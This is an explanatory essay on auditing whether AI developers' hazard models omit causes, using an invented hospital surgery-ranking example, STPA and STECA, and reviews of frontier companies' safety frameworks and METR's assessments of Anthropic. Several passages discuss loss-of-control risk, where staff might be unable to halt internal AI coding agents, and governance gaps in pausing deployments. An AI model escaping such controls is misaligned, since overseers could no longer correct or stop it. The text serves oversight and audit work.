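# Auditing whether an AI developer's hazard model left out variables a reasonable developer would include

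## What a hazard model is and how a variable comes to be missing

A hazard model is a developer's account of what could go wrong with a system and what would cause it. Makers of aircraft and medical devices have long written such accounts before putting a product into use. Developers of AI systems now write them too, as threat models, risk registers, or lists of tests that a system must pass before release. Most of the later safety work is based on this account. Engineers test for the causes it lists and build safeguards against them, or at least argue that they do not matter. They do none of this for a cause the account leaves out, and the omission can remain until somebody is hurt or an outsider looks for missing causes.

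An audit for omissions is an outside check on the hazard model. The auditor works out which causes the developer considered, searches independently for others, and judges whether a reasonable developer would have included each of them. The search methods come mostly from safety engineering, and the standard for judging omissions comes mostly from negligence law.

Here, a loss is an outcome that the people affected want to avoid, such as a death or a leak of private data. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss when surrounding conditions are bad enough. A car with worn brakes is in a hazardous state even on a dry, empty road, and the loss follows when it rains and a child is on the crossing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) uses "hazard" more broadly,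 for any source of potential harm. The narrower sense is more practical because it covers things the carmaker can change, such as the brakes, and leaves out things it can't, such as the rain.

A variable is a factor that can take different values and that changes the chance or size of a loss. A causal model is a set of variables together with equations that fix how each one depends on the others. Joseph Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2018) gives the example of a forest fire. L is 1 if lightning strikes, MD is 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and FF is 1 if the forest burns; each is otherwise 0. If either source of fire is enough, then FF = max(L, MD). The equation works like an assignment in a computer program, so we can set MD to 0, leave the rest unchanged, and see whether the forest still burns, which is the kind of comparison that causal claims rest on.

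The choice of variables therefore limits what anyone can conclude from a model. In Halpern's example, a man named Sam has lung cancer. If the model has no variable for smoking, nobody can conclude from it that smoking caused the cancer. Leaving smoking out is worse than giving it too little weight, because no setting of the other variables represents "Sam never smoked", so nobody can use the model to ask whether smoking was a cause. People may still explain Sam's cancer using the variables the model does have.

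Every model leaves things out, often rightly. A fire needs oxygen and dry wood, for example, but Halpern allows the modeller to fold all such conditions into a single background variable without describing each one. An omission in the auditor's sense is therefore a variable, value or interaction that affects a loss and is missing from the hazard model, rather than any factor left unnamed. The background variable still deserves some suspicion, because a phrase like "under normal operating conditions" can hide many causes.

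### An invented example

Suppose a hospital buys an AI system to rank patients waiting for surgery. The example, including the figures below, is invented. Each evening the system reads the patients' records and proposes an order, and a human coordinator approves the list or changes it. The loss is death or lasting injury because an operation came too late. The hazard is an approved list that ranks an urgent patient too low. Many such lists do no harm, because an operating slot comes free or the patient's condition stays stable.

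The developer has modelled three causes. For any one urgent patient, let R be 1 if the system makes a ranking error, M be 1 if part of the record is missing, and O be 1 if the coordinator overrides the proposed place. Let P be 1 if the proposed list places the patient too low. Either a ranking error or a missing record entry has this effect, so P = max(R, M). An override corrects the place if it was wrong but introduces an error if it was right, so the hazard is H = |P − O|. The model is reasonable. It treats the coordinator as both a safeguard and a source of error, and the developer can measure how often each cause occurs and calculate how often the hazard should occur.

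### Five ways a variable goes missing

In the simplest case, a variable is missing because nobody thought of it. Suppose the system correctly ranks a patient on Monday evening for an operation on Thursday, and the patient gets worse on Wednesday. R, M and O are all 0, so the equation gives H = 0, even though an urgent patient is now too low on the list. The missing variable is the change in the patient's condition after ranking. The developer's files will contain no record of it, so only a fresh search can find it.

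Sometimes the developer knows of a factor but draws the system's boundary to exclude it. The number of lists the coordinator has to approve in a shift surely affects how carefully the coordinator reads them, but the developer may regard staffing as the hospital's business. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) call this the framing trap in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. In their case, which is close to the theatre example, a court uses a tool that scores defendants' risk, and the tool's makers guarantee that decisions made at certain thresholds will keep racial disparity below some figure. But judges follow the scores only some of the time, so the thresholds that take effect in court are different, and the guarantee can fail even though the software works as promised.

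Boundaries are hard to draw for general-purpose AI. Ziosi and colleagues find little practical guidance for systems built from several vendors' parts and no standard way to list dependencies, which leaves blind spots where the parts join. A developer cannot model the whole hospital, but it can record where its model stops.

A variable can also be present with too narrow a range of values. In the theatre model, a record is either complete or missing something, but a real record can be complete and wrong, with last year's scan or another patient's blood results in it. Halpern makes the same point with an election. If each voter's variable has only two values, one for each candidate, the model cannot represent a voter who stayed at home, so it needs a third value. An auditor who checks only the names of the variables can easily miss this kind of omission, because "missing records" is already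 on the list.

A hazard model can include every relevant variable and still leave out an interaction between them. In the forest example, changing max(L, MD) to min(L, MD) describes wood so wet that it burns only when lightning and a match occur together, which makes fires much rarer. In the hospital example, the missing interaction makes the hazard more common than the model predicts. Suppose records are incomplete for 2% of urgent patients, and coordinators corrected 90% of bad placings in a trial where the records were complete. The developer multiplies 0.02 by 0.10 and expects the hazard to arise this way for 0.2% of urgent patients. But the coordinator reads the same record as the system. If the missing page is the one that showed the urgency, the coordinator may catch only 10% of these cases, and the true figure would be 0.02 × 0.90, or 1.8%, nine times the estimate.

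Finally, the developer may have considered a variable and dropped it without recording why. For example, a surgeon advising the developer might point out in March that departments grade urgency differently, and the point might appear in the March draft of the hazard list but not in the April one. Somebody may have checked and found the differences trivial, or may have deleted the entry by accident while tidying the spreadsheet. Ziosi and colleagues write that a risk register, the document in which an organisation lists the risks it has identified, should also record the scope and assumptions behind the list, the methods of identification, and successive versions. If the developer recorded its reason, the auditor can test it. Otherwise the auditor knows only that the developer once considered the variable, which will matter a good deal in deciding whether the developer was at fault.

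### Why testing alone does not cure an omission

Testers usually use the hazard model to decide what to vary. The theatre developer will feed the system difficult cases, delete pages from records and watch coordinators override the list. Each of these tests sets R, M or O, but none of them includes a patient who waits until Thursday, so even ten thousand passes would be good evidence about only three of the four causes.

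Large AI companies describe the same dependence in their own procedures. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centres its risk assessment on evaluations that test "the specific threats and risk scenarios identified through our threat modeling". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses almost the same phrase. This is a sensible way to choose tests, but it means a scenario absent from the threat model has no test of its own.

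Nor does it help much to hold back some of the data and check predictions against it. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, point out that a random split of one dataset can leave the same flaw in both halves, and that no amount of optimising over recorded variables can show that the necessary ones are among them. They give the standard formula for what an omission does to a linear model. Let an outcome Y depend on X₁ with coefficient β₁ and on X₂ with coefficient β₂. An analyst who leaves out X₂ estimates for X₁ a slope b₁, where

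b₁ − β₁ = β₂ × Cov(X₁, X₂) / Var(X₁).

In the hospital example, let Y be days of delay, X₁ the number of documents missing from a patient's record, and X₂ the number of vacant nursing posts on the ward. Suppose that each missing document adds 2 days and each vacant post adds 3. Suppose also that short-staffed wards lose more paperwork, so that each additional missing document is associated with 0.5 more vacant posts on average. An analyst who ignores staffing gets a slope of 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5 days per document. Held-out patients from the same hospital will show the same slope, because the same wards are short of nurses in both halves of the data. The model may forecast delays at that hospital well enough, and Mukundan and colleagues note that such associations can be useful. But if the developer acts on the estimate and recovers the missing documents, it will save 2 days per document instead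 of the 3.5 it expected.

Some kinds of testing reveal causes that nobody modelled. A trial on a live ward includes patients whose condition is worsening, even if the developer has no variable for them. Monitoring after release can also reveal such causes, and both Google DeepMind and OpenAI include it in their risk assessment. These methods work only if somebody records the outcome and traces it back to the cause. If the cause is found only after release, patients will already have been harmed.

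### Two questions for the auditor

Auditors have reason to ask separately whether a variable is missing, which is a question of fact, and whether it should have been included, which is a judgment against a standard. The two questions are separate because different evidence settles them.

The first question is factual once the auditor has named a loss and a scope. Halpern holds that a situation need not have a single "right" model, and that people who agree on what causation is may still dispute which model describes the world better. But with the loss and scope named, the dispute narrows to whether a change in the patient's condition between Monday and Thursday alters the chance of a late operation, and whether the developer's model can represent that change, both of which evidence can settle. Any evidence can be used here, including an accident that happened long after release.

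The second question allows far less information. The standard is a hypothetical reasonable developer who has the skill and care that the law or the auditor expects of the profession, and who knows only what was available on the cut-off date, the day of the decision to deploy. Halpern describes a doctor whose treatment kills a patient. The doctor certainly caused the death, but perhaps he is not to blame if he had no idea that the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure. In legal argument, what he should have known may be what counts, and the formal definition of blame turns that idea into a calculation.

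Whether a variable was missing and whether a reasonable developer would have included it are separate questions. Suppose that a year after deployment at the hospital, researchers discover that a common painkiller masks the symptom on which the ranking relies. The hazard model omitted the painkiller, but no reasonable developer would have included it. The model also omitted the possibility that a patient would get worse, which any surgeon could have mentioned. An auditor who treats the two questions as one will tend either to blame the developer for the painkiller because it looks obvious now, or to leave it out of the findings because "nobody could have known."

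### How AI companies say they identify hazards

By November 2025 at least twelve companies had published safety frameworks for their most advanced models, more than twice as many as at the start of the year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). These documents set out which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) looked at what Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had published and found no description of a systematic method for identifying those dangers, only mentions of expert workshops, internal discussion and expert forecasting. In the same month Google DeepMind (2025) said its assessments included "systematic risk identification".

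AI companies face outside pressure for more structure. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to following a specified process for compiling a list of systemic risks, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares the frameworks of five companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) with that requirement. Three of the four companies that Mylius examined have issued newer documents.

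In the April 2026 version of its framework, Google DeepMind says it draws on internal risk taxonomies, in-house expertise and relevant outside research to identify risks. It has chosen four domains from these sources: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined domain for automated AI research and misalignment (AI systems acting against their developers' intentions). It also commits to keep looking for others. Taxonomies reduce blind spots, but Ziosi and colleagues relay a warning that they can give a misleading sense of completeness.

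OpenAI's governance framework, published on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), refers to "a variety of structured processes" for identifying risks. The passage lists contributors, including academics, independent specialists, an industry body and government agencies, but does not name any of the processes. OpenAI still bases its handling of the most serious risks on its older Preparedness Framework. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting that older framework.

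Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of 8 July 2026) gives an auditor the most to work with. It commits the company to publishing regular Risk Reports, each of which must state how the company chose the threats to assess. Internal experts draft each report, and colleagues then comment on gaps in the analysis. The first report, Anthropic explains in its introduction, covers "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks" and gives reasons for the choice. This comes close to the recorded reason that the hospital's April draft lacked. In some circumstances, the policy also provides for outside reviewers, who are to comment on the adequacy of the information, the rigour of the analysis, any disagreements and possible ways to reduce risk. The policy doesn't separately list missing threats among these topics, although a reviewer could raise one as a disagreement.

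The three newer documents give more detail about who takes part and what they draw on than the ones Mylius read. But none of their passages on choosing risks describes a procedure that a second team could repeat to compare results. All three also focus on catastrophe. OpenAI's benchmark is a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and a theatre list that harms one patient at a time would always fall far below that. Ziosi and colleagues add that company frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and tends to do, and cover the setting in which people use it less systematically. The coordinator's workload is part of that setting. A company may search more methodically in private than it describes in public, and an auditor can find that out only from its internal records and staff.

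## Finding out what the developer actually modelled

Before auditors can say that a cause is missing, they have to know what the developer's hazard model contains. Few developers keep the whole model in one place. Parts are in published policies, parts are in spreadsheets and test scripts, and some are only in the memory of people who attended a meeting, so auditors have to reconstruct it. They will wrongly report a cause as missing if the reconstruction leaves out something the developer considered, and will overlook a real omission if it includes something the developer did not consider.

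### From documents to variables

Public documents are the easiest to get. Safety frameworks show which kinds of harm a company watches for. A system card describes how the company tested a particular model. In a risk report, the company argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. The auditor will also want the company's internal risk register, test plans and minutes of safety meetings.

An auditor can find variables in a test plan even if it names none, because whatever the testers change is a variable. If the developer of the theatre-list system has a script that deletes pages from patients' records, the auditor can infer the variable M (part of the record is missing). M has only two values, because no test puts another patient's blood results in the file. Meeting minutes are the best place to find causes that somebody raised and the developer then dropped, such as the surgeon's point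 about how departments grade urgency.

The auditor can record each finding in a table that lists the variable, its possible values, the losses it affects, and the document and date. The table should show whether the developer used the variable or only mentioned it. If the developer noted in the register that busy coordinators make mistakes, but did not account for workload in any test, estimate or safeguard, then it knew of the factor and did not model it. This is usually a worse finding for the developer than if nobody had thought of workload.

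It is sensible to show the developer the finished table and ask for corrections, while keeping the uncorrected copy. The developer will often be right that the auditor missed something, but it should be able to support its corrections with a document written before it decided to deploy.

For systems that public bodies use, an auditor may have no safety framework to start from. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes an alternative based on algorithm registers, in which public bodies list the algorithms they use. The researchers asked participants from outside the project to map who controls what around a system, and chose them partly for their knowledge of its setting. In the hospital, a ward nurse could probably correct the auditor's map quickly.

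### Why every item needs a date

The auditor rebuilds the model as it stood on the cut-off date. Suppose the theatre developer approved its launch on 1 June. In September it hands over a register that includes a row for patients who get worse while they wait. The version history shows that an engineer added the row on 9 July, after a complaint. The variable was missing on 1 June, but an auditor who saw only the September export would conclude that it had been included.

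Published documents change too, as happened with a February 2026 report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development (R&D). METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, reviewed the argument and published two versions of its review in May. The original review covers the report as METR first received it, and the updated one covers changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. METR recommends the original review to readers. An auditor asking what Anthropic had modelled in February also needs that version, because a corrected report would make points supplied by reviewers look like Anthropic's own.

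A document written after the cut-off date can still be good evidence of what the developer knew before it. Anthropic's next risk report came out in August, but METR refers to the models it assessed as the "July 15th models". So the auditor should note both the date each item was written and the date its contents describe. For registers and test plans, the auditor should ask for the full version history rather than the latest copy. Interviews can fill gaps, but people who know how things turned out tend to remember their earlier doubts as clearer than they were. If someone's memory conflicts with minutes taken at the time, the auditor should normally rely on the minutes.

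### Reading public documents for silences with STECA

Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which Fleming introduced in 2015, gives an auditor a way to notice what a document lacks, which is harder than listing what it contains. Its input is a concept of operations, which describes who will control a planned system, what they may do and what information they will get back.

AI companies do not publish concepts of operations, so Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues wrote one for a generic frontier developer in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). They assembled it from the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with system cards, risk reports and legislation. They studied the use of AI coding agents inside the company that develops them, and the danger that staff would no longer be able to constrain, audit, reverse or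 halt the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm.

They then went through the description in two passes. Pass 1 uses only the published frameworks and the law. The analysts write down each control action, who carries it out, what feedback that person or team receives, and what picture of the system they act on. They check whether each loop is complete, whether somebody holds each safety responsibility, and whether the different controllers coordinate. Where the sources don't describe part of the governance structure, the analysts record an absence rather than assume what a sensible company would do. From the resulting model they derive requirements the published arrangements must meet to make sense.

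Pass 2 compares those requirements with other evidence, such as operational research, whistleblowers' accounts and investigation findings. The analysts mark each requirement "evidenced", "violated" or "unknown", and request a specific disclosure for every "unknown".

In the hospital example, suppose the developer's published policy allows the ranking system to be suspended "if problems arise". In pass 1, the auditor records the action (suspend) and leaves the controller and the feedback blank. The requirement is that a named person can suspend the system and is told about late operations. The auditor would mark this as evidenced after seeing a rota that gives the duty manager this power and the weekly figures on delays. The auditor would mark it as violated after seeing an email from a manager who spent three days looking for someone with the authority to switch the system off. If the auditor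 has neither document, the requirement stays unknown and the auditor asks for the rota.

In Pass 1, Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 points of incompleteness or inconsistency across a control model with 21 rows. The public record covered monitoring and enforcement fairly fully, but it had much less on who sets policy and how the people in charge coordinate. Three patterns stood out.

The documents describe four actions without naming the person or team responsible: managing access policy, assessing catastrophic risk and summarising it each quarter, pausing or restricting the system, and reporting incidents. They also leave out the feedback to whoever does these jobs. Carlucci and colleagues regard the risk assessments and quarterly summaries as the most striking case, because the law already requires them and outsiders might expect to be able to verify them.

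Elsewhere the documents name four enforcement mechanisms but not who wrote the policies they enforce. Without an owner who reviews a policy as a whole, a series of individually reasonable exceptions can make it much weaker. The only later check the documents describe is a review of each change on its own.

The last pattern concerned the power to widen or narrow a deployment. The public record lists a controller who can widen it by allowing temporary use before an audit, but nobody with a matching power to narrow it.

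These findings describe a composite company, so they are less useful for auditing a real one. If only one company publishes a detail, the composite includes it, so an individual company's record may have more gaps than the study found. Carlucci and colleagues used the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy and the 2025 frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and all three companies have issued newer documents since. The method also depends on judgment. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts would draw the control structure differently from the same sources, and they offer theirs as one defensible reading. They used a language model to help parse the governance description and check findings against the sources, and reviewed its output by hand. An auditor with enough time could have two people do pass 1 separately and compare the absences they find.

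### Why silence does not prove an omission

Companies have many reasons not to publish something they have done. The detail may help an attacker or a competitor, or the writer may have thought it too dull to include. Carlucci and colleagues say that the missing controllers may well exist inside companies, but they have shown that an outsider cannot confirm it. A developer can close such a gap by disclosing the missing element or explaining why the arrangement is coherent without it.

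The request to the developer should therefore be narrow enough for one or two documents to settle. For the governance gaps above, the requests might look like this:

| Silence in the public record | What may be true inside | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody named to assess catastrophic risk | A team does it under an internal title | The team's written mandate and its last assessment before the cut-off date |
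| Nobody named to pause or restrict a deployment | Senior managers assume they can | A written delegation of authority, and the record of a real or rehearsed pause |
| No owner for the policies behind enforcement | Each team maintains its own | The change history, with an author and a reason for each exception |
| Nobody named to report incidents | Staff follow an unpublished procedure | The procedure, and one report traced from sender to recipient |

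A mandate is weaker evidence than it seems if nothing shows that anyone used it, so most rows also require a record of use.

The blogger Mowshowitz observes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic left cyber risk out of the core threat models in its August report. An auditor should record this as "absent from the core threat models, August 2026", then look for an analysis of cyber risk elsewhere, in a system card or an internal file, and for a reason Anthropic left it out. "Omitted" would be a fair description only if the developer had the chance to produce such an analysis and could not. If the developer refuses to answer, the entry stays "unknown", though a published list of refusals is useful in itself.

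### What outsiders, auditors and courts can see

An outsider has only what the company publishes and what leaks, but that can be a lot. Anthropic's August report ran to 186 pages and described three threat models, covering misalignment, automated R&D, and chemical and biological weapons. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used the report to rebuild the misalignment model, concentrating on that one because Anthropic had set it out more formally than the other two. An outsider can usually rebuild a model in about as much detail as the developer chose to write down.

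A contracted auditor sees more, within the terms of the contract. For the February report, Anthropic gave METR passages redacted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. In October, Anthropic went further and announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, which aims to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work with company equipment. Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

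An auditor should negotiate access to the evidence and freedom to publish it as separate terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the review or cut any part of it. They saw only the internal version of the August report, and Anthropic cut nothing from their review. METR's study of R&D at Anthropic, published 16 days later, drew on far more internal evidence, but much of that evidence was redacted. Two cases prove little, but a company plausibly has more to hide from competitors when a reviewer has seen more.

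A court can compel disclosure. In a US federal civil case, each side can demand any relevant material that is not legally privileged, if the demand is proportionate to the case, and can question the other side's staff under oath. If the material is a trade secret, a judge can restrict who sees it, so the developer no longer has the final say over disclosure. This is the best route to drafts, deleted register entries and emails about why somebody dropped a cause. But it is available only once there is a lawsuit, often after people have been hurt. Lawyers' confidential advice remains protected, and a court cannot obtain records that were never made. A legislature can also compel disclosure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a call by the journalist Kelsey Piper for Congress to subpoena Anthropic over the evidence that METR could not publish.

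Carlucci and colleagues propose a compromise in which public reports contain summary or redacted operational data and a designated auditor receives the full data under confidentiality. This would work reasonably well for an audit of omissions, though the public would still have to trust the auditor about the data left out of public reports.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work on the two risk reports shows that the rebuilt model can look different depending on who is reading. METR wrote that the overall argument in Anthropic's February report missed the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it fully. The argument covered full automation but not the long stretch before it, much as the election model had no value for a voter who stays at home. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR still agreed that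 the risk was very low, partly because of evidence that had appeared since the AI model's release, so a hazard model can lack an important variable and still lead to the right conclusion.

By August Anthropic was estimating the speed-up from AI in its reports, and the dispute was now about its size. A factor of 2 mattered because the company's policy refers to a doubling of the pace that progress had before AI assistance. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public with what METR could read. In public, the company reported a significant speed-up but put it below a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration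 of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had included acceleration in its hazard model this time, but its public report left out much of the uncertainty about it, including the possibility that the models had already crossed the threshold. An outsider working from the public report would have reconstructed a more confident model than the one Anthropic held.

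METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, reports that the evaluators could share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to Mowshowitz, the redacted material included the analysis of what might slow the acceleration down. This loss matters for an audit of omissions because the bottlenecks a developer assumes are part of its hazard model, and an outsider would want to check them.

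METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. By Brinsa's account, METR still thought readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Most of the team thought Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Given that range, the August wording is better described as understated than as false.

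### Duties to disclose and to hire auditors

California now requires some developers to publish part of what an auditor needs. Its law SB 53 was signed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The main duties apply to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As enacted, the law requires these companies to publish a framework covering how they assess catastrophic risk and how they use third parties to do so, and to publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries about risks from their internal use of models, by default every three months.

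SB 53 also lets a company redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what it publishes. The company must describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it as far as it safely can, and must keep the unredacted text for five years. The retained text makes it much easier to establish later what the company had written by the cut-off date. The act does not require an independent audit or a list of causes that the company considered and rejected.

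The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to regulating the hazard model. Under the July 2025 version, a signatory lists risks that could stem from its model, analyses their nature and sources, and decides which are systemic. The systemic risks must always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The signatory then writes scenarios for each risk it has identified. It reports the process and results to the EU's AI Office, while the public gets at most a summary. An auditor who can obtain the full report will have a dated account of how the developer built its list, which is more than any public framework offers. Signing the code is voluntary, but the underlying AI Act is binding and, from August 2026, lets the European Commission request documents and appoint independent experts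 to evaluate a model.

On 3 December 2026 the White House announced the newest US commitments, a set of deadlines agreed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, all signatories of a September accord. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date, according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

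These pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The published commitments also do not ask them to check whether a company's list of hazards is complete. Whether they can check this will depend on the contracts the companies sign this month, particularly on whether those contracts cover risk registers and their version histories as well as the models.

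## Searching for missing causes by analysing control (STPA)

Once auditors have rebuilt the developer's hazard model, they need to compare it with a reference list, which is their own list of variables that affect the losses in question. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) gives them a fixed order in which to search for these variables. If they relied on general knowledge instead, they would probably forget many of the same things as the developer. STPA grew out of the work of Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT, and belongs to the same family as STECA, the method for finding gaps in published documents. The standard guide is the handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018).

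Mylius suggests that AI companies could use STPA to check the coverage of their existing measures, such as capability thresholds and model evaluations. An auditor uses STPA in a similar way, but starts from the system and looks at the developer's list only afterwards.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In older methods of hazard analysis, an engineer estimates how often each part of a system fails and combines the estimates into a figure for the whole. Leveson and Thomas point out that this works only if the parts behave the same alone as they do together, and if no feedback loops connect them. Those assumptions were accurate enough for most electromechanical machines. They are much less reliable for systems that depend heavily on software and people, where an accident can happen even when every part does what its designers intended.

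One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that used engines to slow its descent. The software had to shut the engines down as soon as the craft landed, which it detected through sensors on the legs. The sensors also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had written it into the software's requirements. The software treated the false signal as a landing and switched off the engines 40 metres above the surface. A list of parts that might break would not have included the cause, because no part broke.

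The hospital patient who gets worse on Wednesday is a similar case. A developer who asks only how the ranking system or the coordinator might make a mistake will never consider that the patient's condition might worsen.

Leveson therefore treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person, a team or a program, acts on a process to keep it within safe limits. It receives feedback about the process and chooses its actions based on its current understanding of the process, which Leveson and Thomas call a process model. Losses occur when this control is inadequate, for example because the process model is out of date. Causes can include missing feedback and badly timed instructions as well as broken parts.

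### Losses, hazards and the boundary

The analysis starts with a list of losses. The developer should not draw up this list alone, since patients may care about losses it has not considered, such as repeated cancellations. The analysts then work back from each loss to hazards, which must be states of the whole system. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping to about seven to ten hazards, because a longer list is harder to check for gaps.

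They also warn against recording a cause as a hazard. If the theatre developer had recorded the hazard as "the software ranks an urgent patient too low", every later step would have looked for reasons why the software might make a mistake, and the analysis could not have found the Wednesday patient's case. Recording it as "the approved list ranks an urgent patient too low" leaves the cause open.

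Analysts then invert each hazard to get a constraint, such as "an approved list must not rank an urgent patient too low." Leveson and Thomas add a second kind of constraint, which requires somebody to detect the hazard if it occurs anyway and act before it does harm. In the hospital, this means asking who is responsible for noticing on Wednesday that Monday's list has gone wrong.

The analysts also have to decide where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas recommend including whatever the designers have some control over. The theatre developer designs the coordinator's screen, decides which alerts to send, and can set conditions for the hospital's use of the product. So an auditor would do better to include the coordinator, the wards and the theatre staff, though the developer might read the recommendation as covering only its software.

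### Drawing the control structure

The next step is to draw a diagram of who controls what, with commands running downwards and feedback running upwards. In the hospital, managers decide how many coordinators work each shift. The coordinator approves lists and changes patients' places on them, and theatre staff carry out the listed operations. For feedback, theatre staff report which operations took place, and nurses enter changes in the patients' records. The ranking system reads those records and sends the coordinator a proposed ranking, which is information rather than a command because the coordinator can reject it.

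An arrow in the diagram means only that a channel exists. Analysts look later for commands that nobody obeys and feedback that is inaccurate.

To find missing feedback, Leveson and Thomas go through each controller's responsibilities and ask what information the controller needs to carry them out. The coordinator is responsible for keeping urgent patients high enough on the list until their operations. To do that, the coordinator must know whether any patient on an approved list has got worse, so the diagram needs an arrow from the wards to the coordinator after approval. The developer's design has no such arrow. The nurse updates the record, but the system uses the new entry only for lists it has yet to propose.

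Gaps of this kind seem to be common. Holthaus writes in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that most software developers design the control path thoughtfully but spend less time, if any, on the feedback path. In one real Google analysis, the control structure had only four boxes, compared with the typical 10 to 15, and the analysts immediately saw that one controller lacked information it needed for its decisions. Holthaus says that choosing how much detail to put in a box is hard, and that a two-day workshop was not enough to teach it well.

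### The four cells for the coordinator's approval

Analysts now take each command in the diagram, which STPA calls a control action, and look for situations where it would lead to a hazard. This can happen in four ways. The controller may fail to give the command when it is needed, give it when it should not, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. The table applies these to the coordinator's approval of Monday's list, which settles Thursday's operations.

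| How the approval can be unsafe | Hospital example | Is the variable in the developer's model? |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The coordinator does not approve the list in time, and theatre staff use an old one without a newly urgent patient | No |
| Given wrongly | The coordinator approves a list that ranks an urgent patient too low | Yes, through ranking errors (R), missing records (M) and overrides (O) |
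| Too early, too late or out of order | The coordinator approves the list before the evening's blood results arrive | Partly, because M covers missing results but not when they arrive |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Monday's approval still stands on Thursday, although a patient got worse on Wednesday | No |

Most of the developer's model sits in one row. That is understandable, since a wrong approval is the mistake that comes to mind first.

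Leveson and Thomas apply the type in the last row only to actions that have a duration, such as holding down a brake. If approval is a single click, an analyst may reasonably write "not applicable". The analyst must then find the action that would end the approval, here reopening the list, and fill in four cells for that as well. The "not given" cell would record that the coordinator does not reopen the list when a patient on it gets worse. Leveson and Thomas show with an aircraft brake that either treatment covers the same problems, provided that somebody has put the ending action in the diagram. The theatre developer never designed a way to reopen a list, so a hurried analyst could write "not applicable" and miss the cause. An auditor should check every "not applicable" entry.

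The auditor can use the context in a cell to identify a variable. Leveson and Thomas require each unsafe control action to state the true conditions that make it unsafe, rather than what the controller believes. Here the context is "after an urgent patient on the list has got worse". The developer's model has no variable that can represent this, so the auditor adds one for the time between the approval and the later change in the patient's condition.

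Let D be that time in days, and let W be the number of days from approval to the operation. Let V be 1 if somebody reopens the list and corrects it in time, and 0 otherwise. For a patient whom the list placed correctly on Monday, the hazard is

H = 1 if 0 < D < W and V = 0; otherwise H = 0.

The developer's equation, H = |P − O|, gives 0 for every such patient. Suppose that an urgent patient has a 1% chance each day of becoming ill enough to need an earlier place, and that nobody reopens a list. The hazard then arises for about 3% of these patients (1 − 0.99³) with a three-day wait, and for 1% with a one-day wait. These figures are invented too, but 3% is more than the corrected estimate of 1.8% for incomplete records, and the developer could reduce it without changing the ranking software.

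The auditor enters the variable even if the developer replies that a nurse would telephone the coordinator, and then asks for evidence about those calls. Leveson and Thomas do not allow an analyst to drop an unsafe action on the grounds that a safeguard exists. STPA is a worst-case method, and the safeguard may not work when it is needed.

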